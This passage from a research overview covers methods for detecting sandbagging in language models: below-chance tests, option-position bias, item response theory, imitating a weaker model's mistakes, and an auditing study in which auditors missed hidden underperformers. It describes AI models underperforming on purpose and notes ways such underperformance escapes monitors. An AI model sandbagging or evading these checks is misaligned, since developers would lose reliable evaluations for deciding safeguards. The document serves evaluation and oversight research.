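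The test misses more moderate underperformance. A model capable of scoring 80% on these questions could score 30% without falling below chance. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that many people who fake an impairment avoid detection by deliberately answering at random. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* also found that people who knew about the test in advance were the hardest to detect.

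Psychologists therefore also use tests that are easier than they look. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* describes one in which people see 50 drawings of common objects and later have to recognise them. Patients with real memory disorders do quite well, so a score below 45 suggests faking, even though guessing would give a score of about 25. This test again needs a forecast, because the cut-off depends on how well genuine patients do.

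In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the below-chance test on three small language models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini). Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so chance was 10%. When told to underperform, none scored below chance in any subject. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama in law.

Qwen and Phi mostly didn't follow the instruction to underperform. But when they were asked for the answer least likely to be correct, Qwen's score was as low as 2.4% in one subject and Phi's was as low as 3.0%, so both could identify correct answers and avoid them. They evidently didn't treat "underperform" as a request to do this.

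When told to underperform, Llama did so by favouring certain letters, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. Cacioli (2026) changed the order of the options in a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*. Llama still chose option E 49.9% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original order. In the new order, it was right 72.1% of the time when E was correct but only 4.3% of the time when A was. On a test where A was always correct, Llama would therefore have scored well below chance without deliberately avoiding the right answer. A below-chance score is good evidence of deliberate avoidance only if the correct answers are spread evenly among the options.

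An observer could have detected Llama's underperformance by counting letters, without any forecast of its score. However, this worked for only one small model following an explicit instruction. Cacioli warns that a more sophisticated model might leave no pattern in the letters, and that the rate of false alarms is unknown.

### What the pattern of errors adds

Two models with the same total score can make different mistakes. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Suppose a target fails easy questions about one dangerous subject but correctly answers harder questions about other subjects. Its total score might look ordinary, but that pattern of answers would be unlikely at any single level of ability.

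On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the method caught selective sandbagging at a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of genuine models. It largely missed models that underperformed uniformly, because their results resembled those of a weaker model. Uniform underperformance changed the overall estimate of ability, but noticing the change requires a genuine earlier result or a good forecast to compare it with.

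The same study found large differences between models of similar ability. Of 8,911 pairs of models, a 40-question test could not tell 41 apart, but even these pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 questions across the full set of tests. Comparing a model's answers to 500 selected questions against stored records correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

To pass for a particular weaker model, a strong model would therefore have to copy the weaker model's mistakes. An independent researcher tested this in 2026 by asking GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to answer as earlier models would, without writing out any reasoning. The main benchmark was GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version of a set of school maths problems.

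On 105 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, GPT-5.4 normally chose the same wrong answer 24 times. When asked to take GPT-4o's likely mistakes into account, it chose the same wrong answer 52 times. Opus showed no such increase in maths and often gave the correct answer anyway. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, the share of questions that Opus also got wrong rose by 7 to 9 percentage points with one version of the request.

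The imitations mostly weren't specific to the model named in the request. The researcher changed only the name and looked at questions where the two named models had given different answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer under both names in 197 of 211 cases (93.4%), and Opus did so in 202 of 209 (96.6%). GPT-5.4 had apparently moved towards the mistakes of a weaker model in general, some of which GPT-4o also made.

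A test on Qwen 3.5 27B supported the same conclusion. The researcher could read the probability Qwen gave each option. Asking Qwen to imitate the other model made it less confident, but the share of questions on which its preferred answer matched the other model's rose only from 56.0% to 56.2%.

This gives a developer limited reassurance, because a sandbagging model doesn't need to imitate any particular model. An honest new model has its own pattern of mistakes, so the developer has no exact pattern to expect, and a sandbagging model could avoid detection by matching a plausible level of ability.

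The experiment took one day and used only requests, not training, so it doesn't show the most that a model could do. Opus may have been unwilling to imitate mistakes rather than unable. The main analysis covered only questions the weaker model got wrong. If GPT-5.4 made mistakes on questions GPT-4o got right, its imitation would be less accurate than the 52 matches suggest.

The weaker models outscored GPT-5.4 on the maths questions when they wrote out their reasoning and GPT-5.4 answered immediately. Reasoning raised Claude Haiku 3's score from 37.6% to 84.8% and GPT-4o mini's from 42.4% to 93.6%, while GPT-5.4 scored 74.4%. A developer who compares a target with a weaker trusted model could let the trusted model reason first, which would raise the score the target has to match.

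### What auditors have detected

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find sandbagging models among honest ones. The auditors received five models, two of which had been made to underperform on certain tests. The researchers could restore the hidden ability with a password that the auditors didn't have. For comparison, the auditors had Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model they knew to be honest, much like a developer with a trusted monitor.

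In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three honest models and missed a sandbagging model called Cedar, which they recommended as the only one safe to deploy.

One of the false alarms came from a wrong forecast. The honest model Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors expected more from what looked like a larger model, and became suspicious when it performed like a small one.

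Prompts meant to reveal hidden ability were also misleading, because they often raised honest models' scores as much as sandbagging models' scores. Detectors that read activations correctly indicated deception in Cedar. But they also raised false alarms about harmless habits, such as using double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the auditors could briefly train the models. Training Cedar on a single example of a correctly solved task restored its performance, and the auditors identified it as a sandbagging model. They also cleared one of the honest models. But they became less suspicious of Oak, the other sandbagging model, which they had correctly flagged before. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly, whereas random guessing would get two or three right.

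The auditors had run out of time to train Oak on the one test where it sandbagged. When the researchers later trained it on that test, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training must also have taught Oak something new. Honest models improved with training too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so an increase after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding its ability.

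The auditors did better in an earlier practice round with simpler models. They caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The study had only ten models in total and one team of auditors, so its detection rates aren't reliable. Models that sandbag because of their own goals might also be harder to restore than models that researchers have made to underperform.

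Other results are more encouraging but cover easier cases. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, asked models further questions after each answer and trained a simple classifier on the probabilities of their replies. The classifier reliably distinguished an ordinary model from one instructed to answer incorrectly or put bugs in code. The study didn't test models that underperformed without being told to.

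Anthropic reported in July 2026 that monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had found no instances of sandbagging. The result is less reassuring if the monitoring was likely to miss sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues' auditors missed Cedar after reading its transcripts closely.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on examples of the test to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether the model was sandbagging. A developer deciding on safeguards can then use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low. The examples have to come from the same kind of task. Training on other tasks raised Cedar's scores because Cedar underperformed widely, but it didn't work against selective sandbagging like Oak's. Someone also has to supply a correct solution, which in this study came from a stronger model.
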